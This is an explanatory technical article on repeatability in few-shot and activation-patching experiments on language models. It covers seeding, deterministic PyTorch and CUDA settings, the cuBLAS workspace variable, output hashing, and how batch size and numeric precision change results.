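# Making few-shot and interpretability experiments repeatable: seeds, bootstrap intervals, deterministic GPU settings and tokenizer checks

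## What can change when an experiment is run again

A language model is a program that takes text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of it. Much of the research on such models consists of small controlled experiments, in which a researcher writes a set of prompts, runs the model on them and compares the resulting probabilities. Some studies also alter the numbers inside the model while it runs, to find out which parts produce a given behaviour. Many models are free to download, so anyone with a suitable computer can in principle repeat such an experiment and check whether the result is the same.

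When an experiment is run again, the result often changes slightly. The difference may appear only in the seventh decimal place, or it may be large enough to overturn the conclusion. Its possible causes are unrelated, ranging from the way a graphics processor (GPU) adds numbers to a stray space in the prompt. Telling them apart requires some knowledge of how the experiments work.

### A few-shot classification experiment

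In few-shot classification, the researcher shows the model how to do a task with examples in the prompt, without changing the model's weights (its learned numbers). The prompt starts with a few demonstrations, each an input followed by its label, such as "barks, fetches sticks: dog". The test item comes next, in the same format but without the label, so the prompt ends after the colon.

The model does not receive this text as words. A program called a tokenizer first cuts it into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary, and passes their ID numbers to the model. For the position after the colon, the model returns a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The researcher looks up two of them. If P(dog) is higher than P(cat), the answer counts as "dog". For k demonstrations, *Noisy Channel Language Model Prompting for Few-Shot Text Classification* (2021) gives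 the quantity in this form:

P(c | x₁, c₁, …, xₖ, cₖ, x)

Here x₁ to xₖ are the demonstration inputs, c₁ to cₖ their labels, x the test item and c a candidate label. The model's answer is the candidate with the highest value, even if its probability is low. For example, if "dog" has a probability of 3% and "cat" has 2%, with the other 95% spread over the rest of the vocabulary, the answer is "dog".

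When a label spans several tokens, the researcher adds up the log probabilities of its tokens and often divides the sum by the label's length, as *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026) did, because shorter labels otherwise have an advantage. That study could score only open-weight models this way. The closed models do not expose their probabilities, so the study had them write out their answers. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), comparing probabilities is now more common for models that have only been pretrained, while checking the written answer is standard for models with further training.

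### The running example: In-Context Fixation

In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) found that replacing the labels in the demonstrations with random ones barely hurt performance on a range of tasks. In *In-Context Fixation*, a May 2026 preprint, Liu examined what happens when the demonstrations all carry the same label.

In the main task, the model reads a description and decides whether it fits a dog or a cat. In the condition that Liu calls garden-path, all eight demonstrations end in "cat" and the test item describes a dog. The control condition has balanced labels. Other conditions assign the labels at random, vary how many of the eight are "cat", or use nonsense labels, either "foo" throughout or a mixture of "foo", "bar", "vex", "nit" and "orb". Three further tasks (positive or negative, hot or cold, big or small) test whether the effect is specific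 to cats and dogs. The six models come from the Pythia, Llama and Qwen families and have between 0.8 and 8 billion weights. All are base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions. Liu scores only the items whose right answer is "dog", because eight "cat" demonstrations would push the model toward the right answer on cat items and hide the effect.

On the main task, accuracy was 0% to 12% in the garden-path condition and 51% to 86% in the control. With mixed nonsense labels, the four models Liu tested put 42% to 67% of their probability on the five nonsense words combined and less than 0.2% on "dog". Liu concludes that a model treats the tokens in the label position as the only permitted answers.

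The collapse is clear, but its reported size varies. For Pythia-1B on the main task, Liu gives a gap between control and garden-path accuracy of 56 percentage points in one table and 64 in another, and mentions 80 in the text. For Llama-3.2-1B, the two tables give gaps of 51 and 70 points. A gap of 64 points needs a control accuracy of at least 64%, so the control accuracy must have changed. The captions don't explain why. Different seeds or test items could well account for the change, given that the control accuracy behind the 56-point gap has a spread of plus or minus 35 points. A seed is the number that starts a pseudo-random generator and so fixes every draw made from it.

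This is a single-author preprint and nobody should take it for a settled standard. It is useful as a running example because Liu states all of these safeguards:

- the seeds, one by one
- confidence intervals from a bootstrap that resamples seeds
- deterministic settings for CUDA, NVIDIA's software for computing on GPUs
- a check, before each experiment, that every label is a single token
- a note on how each model family handles the beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token, a marker that some tokenizers place before the text

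Liu also promises to release the code, the prompt templates and the raw probabilities for each item.

### An activation-patching experiment

Accuracy shows that the model picks the wrong label, but not where in the model this happens. To find out, Liu used activation patching. Activations are the intermediate numbers that each layer computes and passes to the next, and patching copies some of them from one run into another to see how the output changes.

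*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes activation patching as three runs. The researcher first runs the model on a clean prompt, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", and stores the activations. The second run uses a corrupted prompt, "The Colosseum is in". The third run uses the corrupted prompt again, but the researcher replaces one component's activation with the one stored from the clean run. If the model now answers "Paris", and did not in the second run, that component probably matters for the answer.

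In Liu's version the garden-path prompt is the corrupted one, and a control prompt with the same test item is the clean one. Liu replaced the output of the attention mechanism, which carries information from earlier tokens to later ones, in three of Pythia-1B's sixteen layers. The score is the share of the gap that the patch closes:

recovery = (patched − corrupted) / (control − corrupted)

Each term is the value of P(dog) in that run. A recovery of 0 means the patch had no effect, and 1 means it restored the control value. *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (2026) calls this ratio "Restore".

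Liu's averages were 0.048 for the corrupted run, 0.431 for the patched run and 0.443 for the control. The formula then gives 0.383 / 0.395, or 97.0%, but Liu reports 98.4%, and rounding in the averages can't explain the difference. Liu probably computed a ratio for each item and then averaged the ratios, which generally gives a different figure from dividing the averages. Liu also excluded 3 of 400 observations because the control and garden-path probabilities were within 0.01 of each other, a precaution that makes sense only if the ratio is computed for each item. The ratio can also exceed 1. When Liu patched eight individual attention heads (the parallel units that make up an attention layer), recovery reached 129.8%, which means that P(dog) rose above its control value.

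The direction of the copying also affects how to interpret the number. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) calls clean-into-corrupted patching "denoising" and the reverse "noising". Denoising tests whether some activations are enough to restore a behaviour, and noising tests whether the behaviour needs them. These can give different answers. If a component C works only when A and B both do, restoring A alone has no effect because B is still corrupted, but corrupting A alone breaks the behaviour. Liu's patch is denoising, so the high recovery means that control activations in these three layers are enough to bring "dog" back. It doesn't show whether the fixation depends on the activations in those layers. When Liu zeroed the heads that seemed to push hardest for the wrong label, P(dog) stayed near zero.

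### Repeating, reproducing, replicating

Another researcher could check the 98.4% by running Liu's own code with the same seeds on the same kind of machine. They could also keep the prompts and the model but write new code or use a different GPU. A more ambitious check would be to write new descriptions of animals and start again. These are different tests, and researchers don't name them consistently.

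*Terminologies for Reproducible Research* (Barba, 2018) found some communities that draw no distinction between "reproducibility" and "replicability", and two camps that use the words in opposite senses. The US National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) uses "reproducibility" for consistent results from the same data, code and conditions of analysis, and "replicability" for consistent results across studies that each gathered their own data. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), which gives badges to papers whose results others have confirmed, used the words the other way round until *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020) swapped them to match other fields. *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* (2026), a chapter about research with language models, again uses "replicability" when the data, code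 and model are the same.

From here on, *repeating* an experiment means running the same code again on the same machine with the same settings. *Reproducing* a result means getting it from the same data with different code or on a different machine. This is slightly looser than the National Academies' definition, which also requires the same code. *Replicating* a result means getting it on new data.

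A new seed can change only part of an experiment. In Liu's patching experiment, the seed only shuffles eight fixed demonstrations, so twenty seeds give twenty orderings of the same demonstrations.

Even a careful rerun can produce a different result. *The Story is Not the Science* (2026) describes an automated check of an interpretability study. The new circuit (the set of model components said to carry out a behaviour) overlapped with the original, but a measure of how well it matched the model's output was 0.72 instead of 0.66. The discrepancy appeared in all three evaluation runs, so an accident in a single run is unlikely to explain it.

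### Why the order of additions changes a sum

Computers round as they add, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. If that order changes between runs, a repeated experiment can give a different result, even though computers are deterministic.

A computer stores most fractional numbers in floating-point form, as a fixed number of significant digits and an exponent that places the point. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* illustrates the consequence with a format that holds only three digits. The exact sum of 1230 and 23.4 is 1253.4, but three digits can hold only 1250, and the rest is lost. Real formats have more digits and the same problem. The article's shortest example uses 1e20, which is computer notation for 1 followed by twenty zeros:

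(0.1 + 1e20) − 1e20 = 0

0.1 + (1e20 − 1e20) = 0.1

In exact arithmetic, these sums are equal. In the standard 64-bit format, though, representable numbers near 1e20 are 16,384 apart, so adding 0.1 to 1e20 gives 1e20 back. In the second line, the two large numbers cancel first, leaving 0.1. Floating-point addition is therefore not associative, meaning that regrouping the terms can change the result.

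The effect does not require enormous numbers. Thinking Machines Lab also added eight numbers (1e-10, 1e-5, 0.01, 1 and their negatives) in 10,000 random orders. The true sum is zero, but the additions produced 102 different answers, all within about 1e-16 of zero.

Running a language model means computing a vast number of long sums, and many things can change the order in which their terms are added. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) attributes the order mainly to the software and the shapes of the inputs. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) points out that two generations of GPU are not guaranteed to use the same order either. Thinking Machines Lab's article includes a test in which a single GPU multiplies the same two matrices a thousand times and gets the same bits every time, so these differences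 in order don't mean that GPUs behave randomly.

Most of these differences are far too small to matter for a probability. They can still affect accuracy, because each item is scored by a yes-or-no comparison. If P(dog) and P(cat) are almost tied, a change in the last digit can switch the item between correct and incorrect. Changes in the chosen answer between runs, whatever the cause, seem to be uncommon. *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026) reports that new runs matched the earlier choices on at least 99.5% of the items in two benchmarks.

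### Four causes, and four ideas of what reproducibility is

Arithmetic is one of four groups of causes, and each goes with its own view of what a reproducible result is.

People who worry most about arithmetic call a result reproducible when **the numbers repeat**, ideally bit for bit. *Reproducible AI Requires Reproducible Randomness* (Bertrand, Schmitt and colleagues, 2026) gives a practical reason for this strict standard. In its hypothetical example, a researcher trains a network many times and mostly gets accuracies between 91% and 94%, but one run gets 74%. Unless the researcher can repeat that run exactly, they cannot track down what went wrong. Liu's deterministic CUDA settings and the listed seeds are meant to make this kind of repetition possible.

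Random draws are a separate source of variation from arithmetic, although people often lump the two together. *Measuring Deep Learning Performance* (2026) follows earlier work in separating the randomness that belongs to the method from the variation that hardware and software add. A few-shot study trains nothing, so the only things drawn at random are which demonstrations go into the prompt, their order, and which nonsense word goes on each line. Fixing the seed repeats only one of the possible draws. On this view, a result is reproducible when the conclusion holds over fresh draws, and the natural safeguard is to run many seeds and report the spread, which is the purpose of Liu's bootstrap.

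The third group concerns tokens. The tokenizer may split a one-word label into two tokens, or one framework may add a BOS token before the prompt where another does not. The experiment then measures the model's response to an unintended prompt. Liu's token check and BOS note address whether **the intended input reached the model**. Rerunning the experiment cannot replace them, because the same wrong input would go in every time.

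The last source of change is the analyst's choices. The gap between 97.0% and 98.4% is a mild example. The choice of metric is a more serious one. Liu measures recovery in probabilities, whereas Zhang and Nanda recommend differences between logits (the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities), partly because probability can miss components that work against the right answer. Circuits can be even more fragile. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) found that small changes in the data or settings produce vastly different circuits. Readers therefore need to know whether **the conclusion survives other defensible analyses**, a property that some authors call robustness, as *Reproducibility of Machine Learning* (2023) notes.

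These groups overlap. Choosing a prompt style, for example, is an analytic decision that also changes the tokens. In *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024), Mixtral-8x7B scored 56.7% on a set of science questions with one common prompt style and 81.3% with another.

A study can in principle satisfy all four views at once, but time and computing power are limited, and each view gives priority to different work. A mistake in the tokens can repeat bit for bit on every machine. A study's last digits may also differ between GPUs even though its conclusion holds for every seed tried, and its author could then reasonably question spending another week on making the digits match.

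## Making a run repeat exactly: seeds and deterministic GPU settings

Suppose a researcher tidies up the code for Liu's patching experiment, reruns it and finds that the average recovery has moved from 98.4% to 98.1%. The tidying may have introduced a bug, or the GPU may have added some numbers in a different order. If the old code gave identical bits on every run, the researcher knows that the edit caused the change. The edit could still be harmless, since it may only have reordered a sum, but the researcher now only has to check the edit.

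Exact repetition also lets regression tests catch much smaller bugs. A regression test reruns a known case after every change to the code and compares the result with a stored one. If results vary between runs of the same code, the test needs a tolerance, and it can miss bugs that change the result by less than that. For example, suppose 400 observations have an average recovery of 98.4% and a bug drops one whose recovery was 90%. The average moves by about 0.02 percentage points, so a test with a tolerance of 0.1 points would miss the bug, while a bit-for-bit comparison would catch it.

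Exact repetition also helps outsiders audit a published number. If they rerun the code on the same kind of machine and get a different result, they know that some part of the code, data, software or hardware differs from what the author used. Without exact repetition, a small mismatch could also be ordinary variation between runs.

Most of these experiments run in PyTorch, a software library for neural networks. PyTorch's *Reproducibility* (2026) similarly argues that deterministic operations are often slower but can save time in debugging and regression testing. PyTorch's developers don't guarantee the same results across releases, individual changes to its code or platforms, or between a CPU and a GPU. The settings below are for rerunning the same program on the same machine with the same software.

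### Seeding every source of random draws

A typical experiment contains several pseudo-random generators, and seeding one of them leaves the others alone. Python, the numerical library NumPy and PyTorch each have a global generator:

```python
random.seed(0)
np.random.seed(0)
torch.manual_seed(0)   # CPU and GPU
```

These three lines don't seed NumPy's separate Generator objects. `np.random.seed` has no effect on them, so each one needs its own seed. Other libraries that draw random numbers may also have their own generators.

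PyTorch's DataLoader, which reads data in batches, can start several worker processes. PyTorch seeds its own random number generator in each worker. It recommends also giving the DataLoader a seeded `generator` and a `worker_init_fn`, a short function that seeds Python and NumPy when a worker starts. A few-shot study with about a hundred prompts can avoid this setup by preparing its prompts in a single process.

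By default, Python hashes strings differently in every new process, so a loop over a set of label words can run in a different order each time, even when the seed is the same. Sorting the words first fixes the order.

Even with every seed set, a global generator is fragile because all parts of the program draw their numbers from one stream. Say the stream begins 7, 2, 9. The script uses the 7 to order the demonstrations and the 2 to pick a nonsense label. The researcher later adds a line at the top that prints a random test item to check that the data loaded. That line now takes the 7, so the ordering gets the 2 and the label gets the 9. The prompts change even though the seed and the code that builds the prompts are the same.

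The extra draw may also be hard to spot. For example, `torch.svd_lowrank`, which computes an approximate matrix decomposition, uses random numbers internally, so adding it to analyse activations can shift every later PyTorch draw.

It is safer to give each purpose its own generator:

```python
order_rng = random.Random(f"{seed}/order")
label_rng = random.Random(f"{seed}/labels")
check_rng = random.Random(f"{seed}/checks")
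```

An extra draw from `check_rng` now has no effect on the order or the labels. The researcher can also create a new generator for each test item by adding the item's ID to the string, so that removing one item doesn't reshuffle the demonstrations for the items after it. This makes it easy to give an item the same ordering in the control and garden-path conditions. The finished prompts are worth saving too, since a later version of a library might produce different draws from the same seed.

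### Atomic additions

Seeds don't control the order in which a GPU adds numbers. A GPU splits a long sum among many threads that run at the same time, and their partial sums must be combined into one total. One way to do this is atomic addition, in which each thread adds its partial sum to a shared memory location as soon as it is ready. The hardware prevents threads from overwriting each other's contributions, but it doesn't fix the order of the additions.

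The rounding error then depends on the order in which the values arrive. Suppose three threads hold 1000, 4 and 4, and the format keeps only three significant digits. If the 1000 arrives first, adding each 4 gives 1004, which rounds back to 1000. If the two 4s arrive first, they add up to 8, and the total of 1008 rounds to 1010.

A GPU can instead add numbers in a fixed tree. In an article about its CUB library, NVIDIA describes how threads combine their values in a set pattern within small groups, then across larger groups, until a second kernel adds the remaining partial sums. The result no longer depends on the timing of the threads, so the same GPU gives the same bits each time. CUB sums this way by default. Atomic addition is typically faster, particularly on small arrays, because it can compute the whole sum in a single kernel. NVIDIA also offers a stricter method that gives the same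 sum on different GPUs but takes 20% to 30% longer on large problems.

Programmers tend to use atomic additions when many values have to be added to one destination. The operations `scatter_add` and `index_add`, which add values into chosen rows of an array, can send many values to the same row. Many values are also added together when computing the gradient of a token's embedding, the vector that represents the token at the model's input. A gradient measures how the output would respond to a small change in each number inside the model. In a prompt with eight demonstrations and a test item, each with one colon, all nine colon positions contribute to the gradient of the colon's embedding.

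Matrix multiplication, which makes up most of the work in a language model, is less of a problem. PyTorch usually leaves it to NVIDIA's cuBLAS library. According to the library's reference guide, *cuBLAS*, all its routines give bit-identical results on every run on GPUs with the same architecture and number of processing units, provided that the library version is the same and only one stream (a queue of operations for the GPU) is active. A few routines have a faster version that uses atomic additions, but programmers have to select it themselves.

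### PyTorch's switches

Two of the best-known settings control cuDNN, NVIDIA's library of neural-network operations. When `torch.backends.cudnn.benchmark` is on, cuDNN times several algorithms for a convolution and uses the fastest. The timings are noisy, so it may pick a different algorithm in the next run. Setting `benchmark` to `False` makes the choice repeatable, but the chosen algorithm may itself be nondeterministic. Setting `torch.backends.cudnn.deterministic = True` restricts cuDNN to deterministic algorithms.

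Both settings concern convolutions, which are common in image models. Pythia and Llama models have none, so these two settings alone do very little to make a Pythia experiment repeat.

The broader switch, `torch.use_deterministic_algorithms(True)`, makes PyTorch use a deterministic version of an operation where it has one and otherwise stop with an error. PyTorch's *torch.use_deterministic_algorithms* lists the operations in each group. On a GPU, `scatter_add_` switches to a deterministic version, while a cumulative sum of fractional numbers raises an error, as does `NLLLoss`, which computes the negative log probability of the right token. A few-shot researcher who gets the `NLLLoss` error can instead read the label's log probability directly from the model's output.

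The list includes `index_put`, which matters for activation patching because it writes values to chosen positions in an array, as in `acts[positions] = stored`. If `positions` contains the same position twice and `stored` has different values for it, the result depends on which write comes last. The switch makes the result repeatable, although the duplicate is probably a bug.

PyTorch's switch also fills newly allocated memory with a known value, so that a program that reads the memory before writing to it gets the same wrong number each time. Since version 2.10, the switch also applies to `torch.compile`, which turns a model into faster code and would otherwise choose some kernels by timing them. The PyTorch team linked its interest in determinism in that release to the growing use of distributed reinforcement learning to train models further.

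PyTorch's documentation is inconsistent about which operations the switch covers. The reproducibility page uses `index_add_` as its example of an operation that raises an error, but the reference page for the switch lists `index_add` among the operations that become deterministic. NVIDIA's *Deterministic Training and Reproducibility*, a guide to its TAO training toolkit, also relies on a deterministic version of `index_add`, so the reproducibility page's example is probably out of date.

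In the forum thread *Embedding became non-deterministic in PyTorch 2.11*, a user who had moved from version 2.8 to 2.12 found that some models no longer repeated, and traced this to a new kernel for embedding gradients that the reference page didn't mention. A developer replied that PyTorch guarantees determinism only with the switch on, and prepared a correction. Code that has always repeated without the switch can therefore stop repeating after an upgrade.

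### Attention backends and the warn_only trap

Attention needs separate treatment because PyTorch has four implementations of it, called backends, and picks one at runtime. The math backend uses ordinary matrix operations. The other three are fused, meaning one kernel does several steps at once to save time and memory.

They differ mostly in the backward pass. A forward pass computes the model's output from its input, and a backward pass then computes gradients. PyTorch 2.13's documentation has a table of the backends, which comes to this:

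| Backend | Forward pass | Backward pass by default | Backward pass with the switch on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math | Deterministic | Deterministic | Deterministic |
| FlashAttention | Deterministic | Not deterministic | Deterministic |
| Memory-efficient | Deterministic | Not deterministic | Deterministic |
| cuDNN | Deterministic | Not deterministic | PyTorch disables this backend |

According to PyTorch, the math backend's operations are deterministic when the switch is on. Version 2.14 came out on 2 September (PyTorch, 2026), so 2.13 is no longer the newest.

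Few-shot scoring and activation patching need only forward passes, so they are less likely to vary between runs than attribution methods that use gradients. Those methods estimate the effects of many components from a single backward pass, which takes much less compute than patching each component separately. With a fused backend and default settings, the estimates can change slightly from run to run, and two components with nearly equal scores can swap places in a ranking.

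Forward passes can differ too, because each backend adds in its own order and PyTorch doesn't guarantee that two of them agree bit for bit on the same inputs. The switch disables the cuDNN backend even when the program computes no gradients, so turning it on halfway through a project can change the last digits of forward-only results. A researcher can avoid this by choosing the backend explicitly with PyTorch's `sdpa_kernel` and recording the choice.

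Adding `warn_only=True` to the switch makes PyTorch print a warning where it would otherwise stop. With this setting, the fused attention backends print one warning and then run their usual nondeterministic backward pass. FlashAttention and the memory-efficient backend both have a deterministic backward pass, but PyTorch uses it only with `warn_only=False`, the default.

In the thread *Reproducibility not possible despite following PyTorch guidelines*, a user training a network had seeded Python, NumPy and PyTorch and set both cuDNN options, but still saw accuracies five points apart. Turning on `torch.use_deterministic_algorithms(True)` led to an error, and fixing that led to another, so the user added `warn_only=True`. The program then ran, with a warning about a loss function. Two runs gave 94.8% and 96.4% on one task, and 83.8% and 81.0% on another. The user asked whether a single nondeterministic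 function could explain this, and someone replied that it was hard to tell and depended on how stable the training was.

NVIDIA's TAO toolkit also uses `warn_only=True`, so models with unsupported operations can still train. It avoids the attention problem by forcing the math backend, which is slower and takes more memory. NVIDIA says that some other operations remain nondeterministic under these settings and that it can't guarantee every model's runs will repeat exactly.

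### Whether the cuBLAS variable is still necessary

Many instructions for repeatable runs also set `CUBLAS_WORKSPACE_CONFIG`, an environment variable (a value that a program receives from the operating system when it starts). It controls the cuBLAS workspace, a piece of GPU memory that cuBLAS uses as scratch space during a calculation.

The workspace affects repeatability when a program runs several streams at once. cuBLAS may then select different workspaces for its routines, and so different internal implementations, which can add numbers in different orders. NVIDIA's guide gives four ways to prevent this. A programmer can provide a separate workspace for each stream, create a separate cuBLAS handle (the object through which a program calls the library) for each stream, or use a related function with their own workspace. The fourth way, setting the variable to `:4096:8` or `:16:8`, is the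 only one that needs no programming.

PyTorch's *CUDA Environment Variables* (2026) gives the format as a size in KiB followed by a count, so `:4096:8` means eight buffers of 4 MiB (32 MiB in total) and `:16:8` means eight buffers of 16 KiB (128 KiB in total). NVIDIA puts the extra memory for `:4096:8` at about 24 MiB and warns that `:16:8` may limit performance. Since 24 MiB is negligible on any GPU that can hold a language model, `:4096:8` is the better choice.

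The variable has to be in place before the program starts using CUDA, because a workspace that already exists won't change to match it. In the forum case above, the user first got an error from an ordinary linear layer and tried to set the variable, without success. A reply suggested that the setting had come too late in the script. Putting it on the command line, in front of `python`, worked:

```
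CUBLAS_WORKSPACE_CONFIG=:4096:8 python experiment.py
```

It is less clear whether anyone still needs to set `CUBLAS_WORKSPACE_CONFIG`. Older versions of PyTorch's *Reproducibility* told users with CUDA 10.2 or later to set it. The older edition of PyTorch's *torch.use_deterministic_algorithms* explains that, with the deterministic switch on, some operations raised an error if the variable was missing. The pages for version 2.13 no longer include the instruction or mention the error. PyTorch removed them deliberately, as the release notes for version 2.10 include the item "Remove outdated checks and docs for cuBLAS determinism". The notes don't explain why the checks were outdated.

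A likely reason is that PyTorch now manages the workspace itself. If it gives each stream its own workspace, it already does what NVIDIA recommends, and the variable adds no protection. But NVIDIA's guide still lists the variable as a remedy, with a note that the behaviour will probably change in a future release. The TAO toolkit also still sets the variable to `:4096:8` to make matrix multiplication deterministic.

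PyTorch no longer requires the variable, but the PyTorch and NVIDIA documentation doesn't establish that every PyTorch program can do without it. Under NVIDIA's guarantee, an experiment that runs on a single stream, as most few-shot and patching scripts do, shouldn't need it. It may still be needed with several streams. Researchers using versions before 2.10 need to set it regardless of the number of streams to avoid the error.

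Whatever value they choose, they should keep it the same and record it, because the workspace size can affect which kernel cuBLAS picks. The PyTorch contributor eqy, in *[cuBLAS] Fix default cuBLAS workspace size and parsing for multiple workspaces (#89027)*, corrected the default size because it was apparently too small for cuBLAS to pick the same kernels as before. Adding the variable to a finished experiment could therefore change the last digits of its results.

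### Running twice and comparing hashes

Even with all these settings, the researcher still doesn't know whether the run repeats. PyTorch has no simple report of which algorithms it used. In the thread *Check if algorithms are in deterministic mode*, the only suggestion was to profile the GPU and look for kernels known to be nondeterministic. Running the experiment twice and comparing the results is much easier.

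The comparison should use hashes. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns any amount of data into a short string, and a change in a single bit gives a different string. This function computes one for a PyTorch array:

```python
def digest(t):
    t = t.detach().cpu().contiguous()
    if t.is_floating_point():
        t = t.double()      # exact, loses nothing
    return hashlib.sha256(t.numpy().tobytes()).hexdigest()
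```

The researcher hashes the token IDs of all the prompts, the logits at the answer position, and the final metric before rounding. In a patching experiment, the clean, corrupted and patched runs should each have their own logit hash. The researcher then runs the whole program again in a fresh process, because a second call in the same process would inherit the first call's string hashing, choice of kernels and workspaces.

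Hashing the token IDs, logits and metric separately makes it easier to find the fault. If the token IDs differ, the two runs had different prompts, and the cause is a missing seed, an unsorted set or a change in the data. If the token IDs match but the logits don't, the arithmetic varied. If only the metric differs, something in the analysis is random, perhaps a bootstrap without a seed. Comparing only the final accuracy would miss many of these differences, because small changes in the logits rarely change which label scores highest.

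Two matching runs are good evidence that a computation repeats exactly, but don't guarantee that a third will match. In *Does scaled_dot_product_attention's backward support reproduce*, a user noticed that FlashAttention's backward pass seemed to use atomic additions, yet got the same output every time they repeated it. The threads may have finished in the same order each time, or the inputs may have been too small for the order to matter. A researcher who needs gradients should therefore keep the deterministic setting on even if the hashes match without it.

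Deterministic settings can slow a run and may not affect any conclusion. To check, the researcher can run the experiment several times with the settings off and see how far the metric moves. If it moves by a hundredth of a point while a change of seed moves it by ten points, differences in the last bits don't matter for the conclusion. For forward-only experiments, though, determinism usually takes only a few lines of code and perhaps a slower attention backend. The slowdown can be small for gradients as well. PyTorch 2.13 added a deterministic backward pass to FlexAttention, its tool for custom attention patterns, with a measured overhead of 0.2% on the step that prepares the attention mask for a sequence of 32,768 tokens.

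The hashes are also worth publishing, together with the GPU model and the PyTorch, CUDA and cuDNN versions. Anyone with the same setup can then check the run in minutes. On another GPU, or with a different batch size, the logits may well have different hashes even if nobody has made a mistake.

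## When exact repetition fails: batch size, precision and hardware

A script can give matching hashes on one machine while the same model, running on a server, gives different answers to the same prompt. Open-source model servers such as vLLM and SGLang process prompts that arrive at about the same time in batches. This makes much better use of the GPU, but users can't control which other prompts share their batch. In a September 2025 article, Horace He and Thinking Machines Lab argue that batching is the main reason servers' answers vary, and that engineers can and should remove the variation. Others prefer to measure and report it.

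### A deterministic server with varying answers

The same request can produce different results because the load on the server changes from moment to moment, and the batch size changes with it. The variation is often attributed to GPU threads finishing in an unpredictable order. That order does affect atomic additions, but according to Thinking Machines Lab, a language model's forward pass usually contains none. The server is therefore run-to-run deterministic, meaning that it returns the same bits if it receives exactly the same requests in the same batches. A single user, however, sees only their own request and not the others in the batch.

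The server lacks batch invariance. *CoRun* (2026) defines a batch-invariant kernel as one that gives a request the same output regardless of what else is in the batch and where the request sits in it. Ordinary matrix multiplication on a GPU doesn't have this property. In Thinking Machines Lab's demonstration, a GPU multiplies a matrix of 2,048 rows by a second matrix, then multiplies the first row alone by the same second matrix. The first row of the result should be the same both times, but the two versions differed by as much as 1669.25. Rerunning the script on the same setup gives the same difference.

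The discrepancy is so large partly because the entries of the example's matrices run evenly from −1,000 to 1,000. The running total for one output climbs to about a billion, then mostly cancels to less than two million. Near a billion, 32-bit floating-point numbers are 64 apart, so each addition there can be off by up to 32. The discrepancy is about 0.1% of the largest results in the row.

### How batch size changes the order of addition

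A large GPU has more than a hundred cores, and a kernel is fast only if it keeps most of them busy. The best way to divide the work among them depends on how much work there is, and therefore on the batch size. This affects three operations in a language model, because only they add up many numbers.

RMSNorm, the simplest, rescales each token's vector by its root mean square, which requires summing the squares of the vector's entries. With a large batch, each core can take a whole vector and add its squares in sequence. With a small batch, this would leave many cores idle, so a fast kernel splits each vector among several cores and combines their partial sums.

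If every sum is rounded to three significant digits, a single core that adds 1000, 4, 4 and 4 in order gets 1000. If two cores split the terms, one gets 1000 and the other gets 8, and their total rounds to 1010.

In matrix multiplication, the kernel cuts the output into tiles, and each core computes all the sums in its tile. An output of 1,024 by 1,024 numbers has only 64 tiles of 128 by 128, too few to fill a large GPU. The kernel may then divide each sum among several cores, a method called split-K after K, the usual name for the dimension being summed over. Batch size can also change which instruction the kernel uses on the tensor cores, the circuits that multiply small blocks of numbers at once. Different instructions may add in different orders.

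Attention also sums over the earlier tokens in the sequence, whose stored values make up the KV cache. A model generates an answer one token at a time, so often the only way to keep the GPU's cores busy is to split the cache among them. A kernel typically makes just enough pieces to fill the GPU, so a cache of 1,000 tokens might be split into four pieces of 250 when the server has few requests and into fewer pieces when it has many.

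The server can also process a long prompt all at once or in chunks, which can change how the additions are grouped. For example, 128 tokens processed together fill four blocks of 32. If 80 are already in the cache and the kernel handles the other 48 separately, it needs three blocks for the cached tokens and two for the rest.

Thinking Machines Lab restores batch invariance by keeping the order of addition the same for every batch size. Its RMSNorm kernel always processes each vector on one core, even if other cores are idle. Its matrix multiplication kernel uses one tile size and one instruction, without split-K, and is about 20% slower than NVIDIA's cuBLAS. Attention over a long cache would be too slow without splitting, so the attention kernel splits the cache into pieces of a fixed size. A cache of 1,000 tokens always becomes three pieces of 256 and one of 232. The server also writes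 new tokens into the cache before the attention kernel starts, so that processing a prompt in chunks doesn't change the result.

To test this, Thinking Machines Lab gave Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0, where the model always picks the most probable next token (greedy decoding). With ordinary kernels it produced 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". With the batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 answers were the same.

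### Precision, GPU count and GPU model

Two laboratories may use different GPU types and numbers of GPUs as well as different batch sizes. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) varied all three. They ran four models with 7 or 8 billion weights on two mathematics benchmarks and three programming benchmarks, using greedy decoding in vLLM. They tested each model in twelve configurations, combining two GPU types (L40S and A100), two or four GPUs, and batches of 8, 16 or 32. NeurIPS later published the paper as *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*.

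They repeated this in three number formats. BF16, a common choice for running language models, takes 16 bits, and the next number it can represent above 1 is about 1.008. FP16 also takes 16 bits, but its steps just above 1 are an eighth as large. FP32 takes 32 bits, and its steps there are about 65,000 times smaller than BF16's.

On AIME'24, a set of 30 competition problems, accuracy had these standard deviations across the twelve configurations, in percentage points:

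| Model | BF16 | FP16 | FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.15 | 5.74 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.60 | 6.00 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 1.30 | 0 |

The two DeepSeek models are reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering. In BF16, the standard deviation of the first model's answer length on a given problem averaged about 9,200 tokens, compared with 211 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

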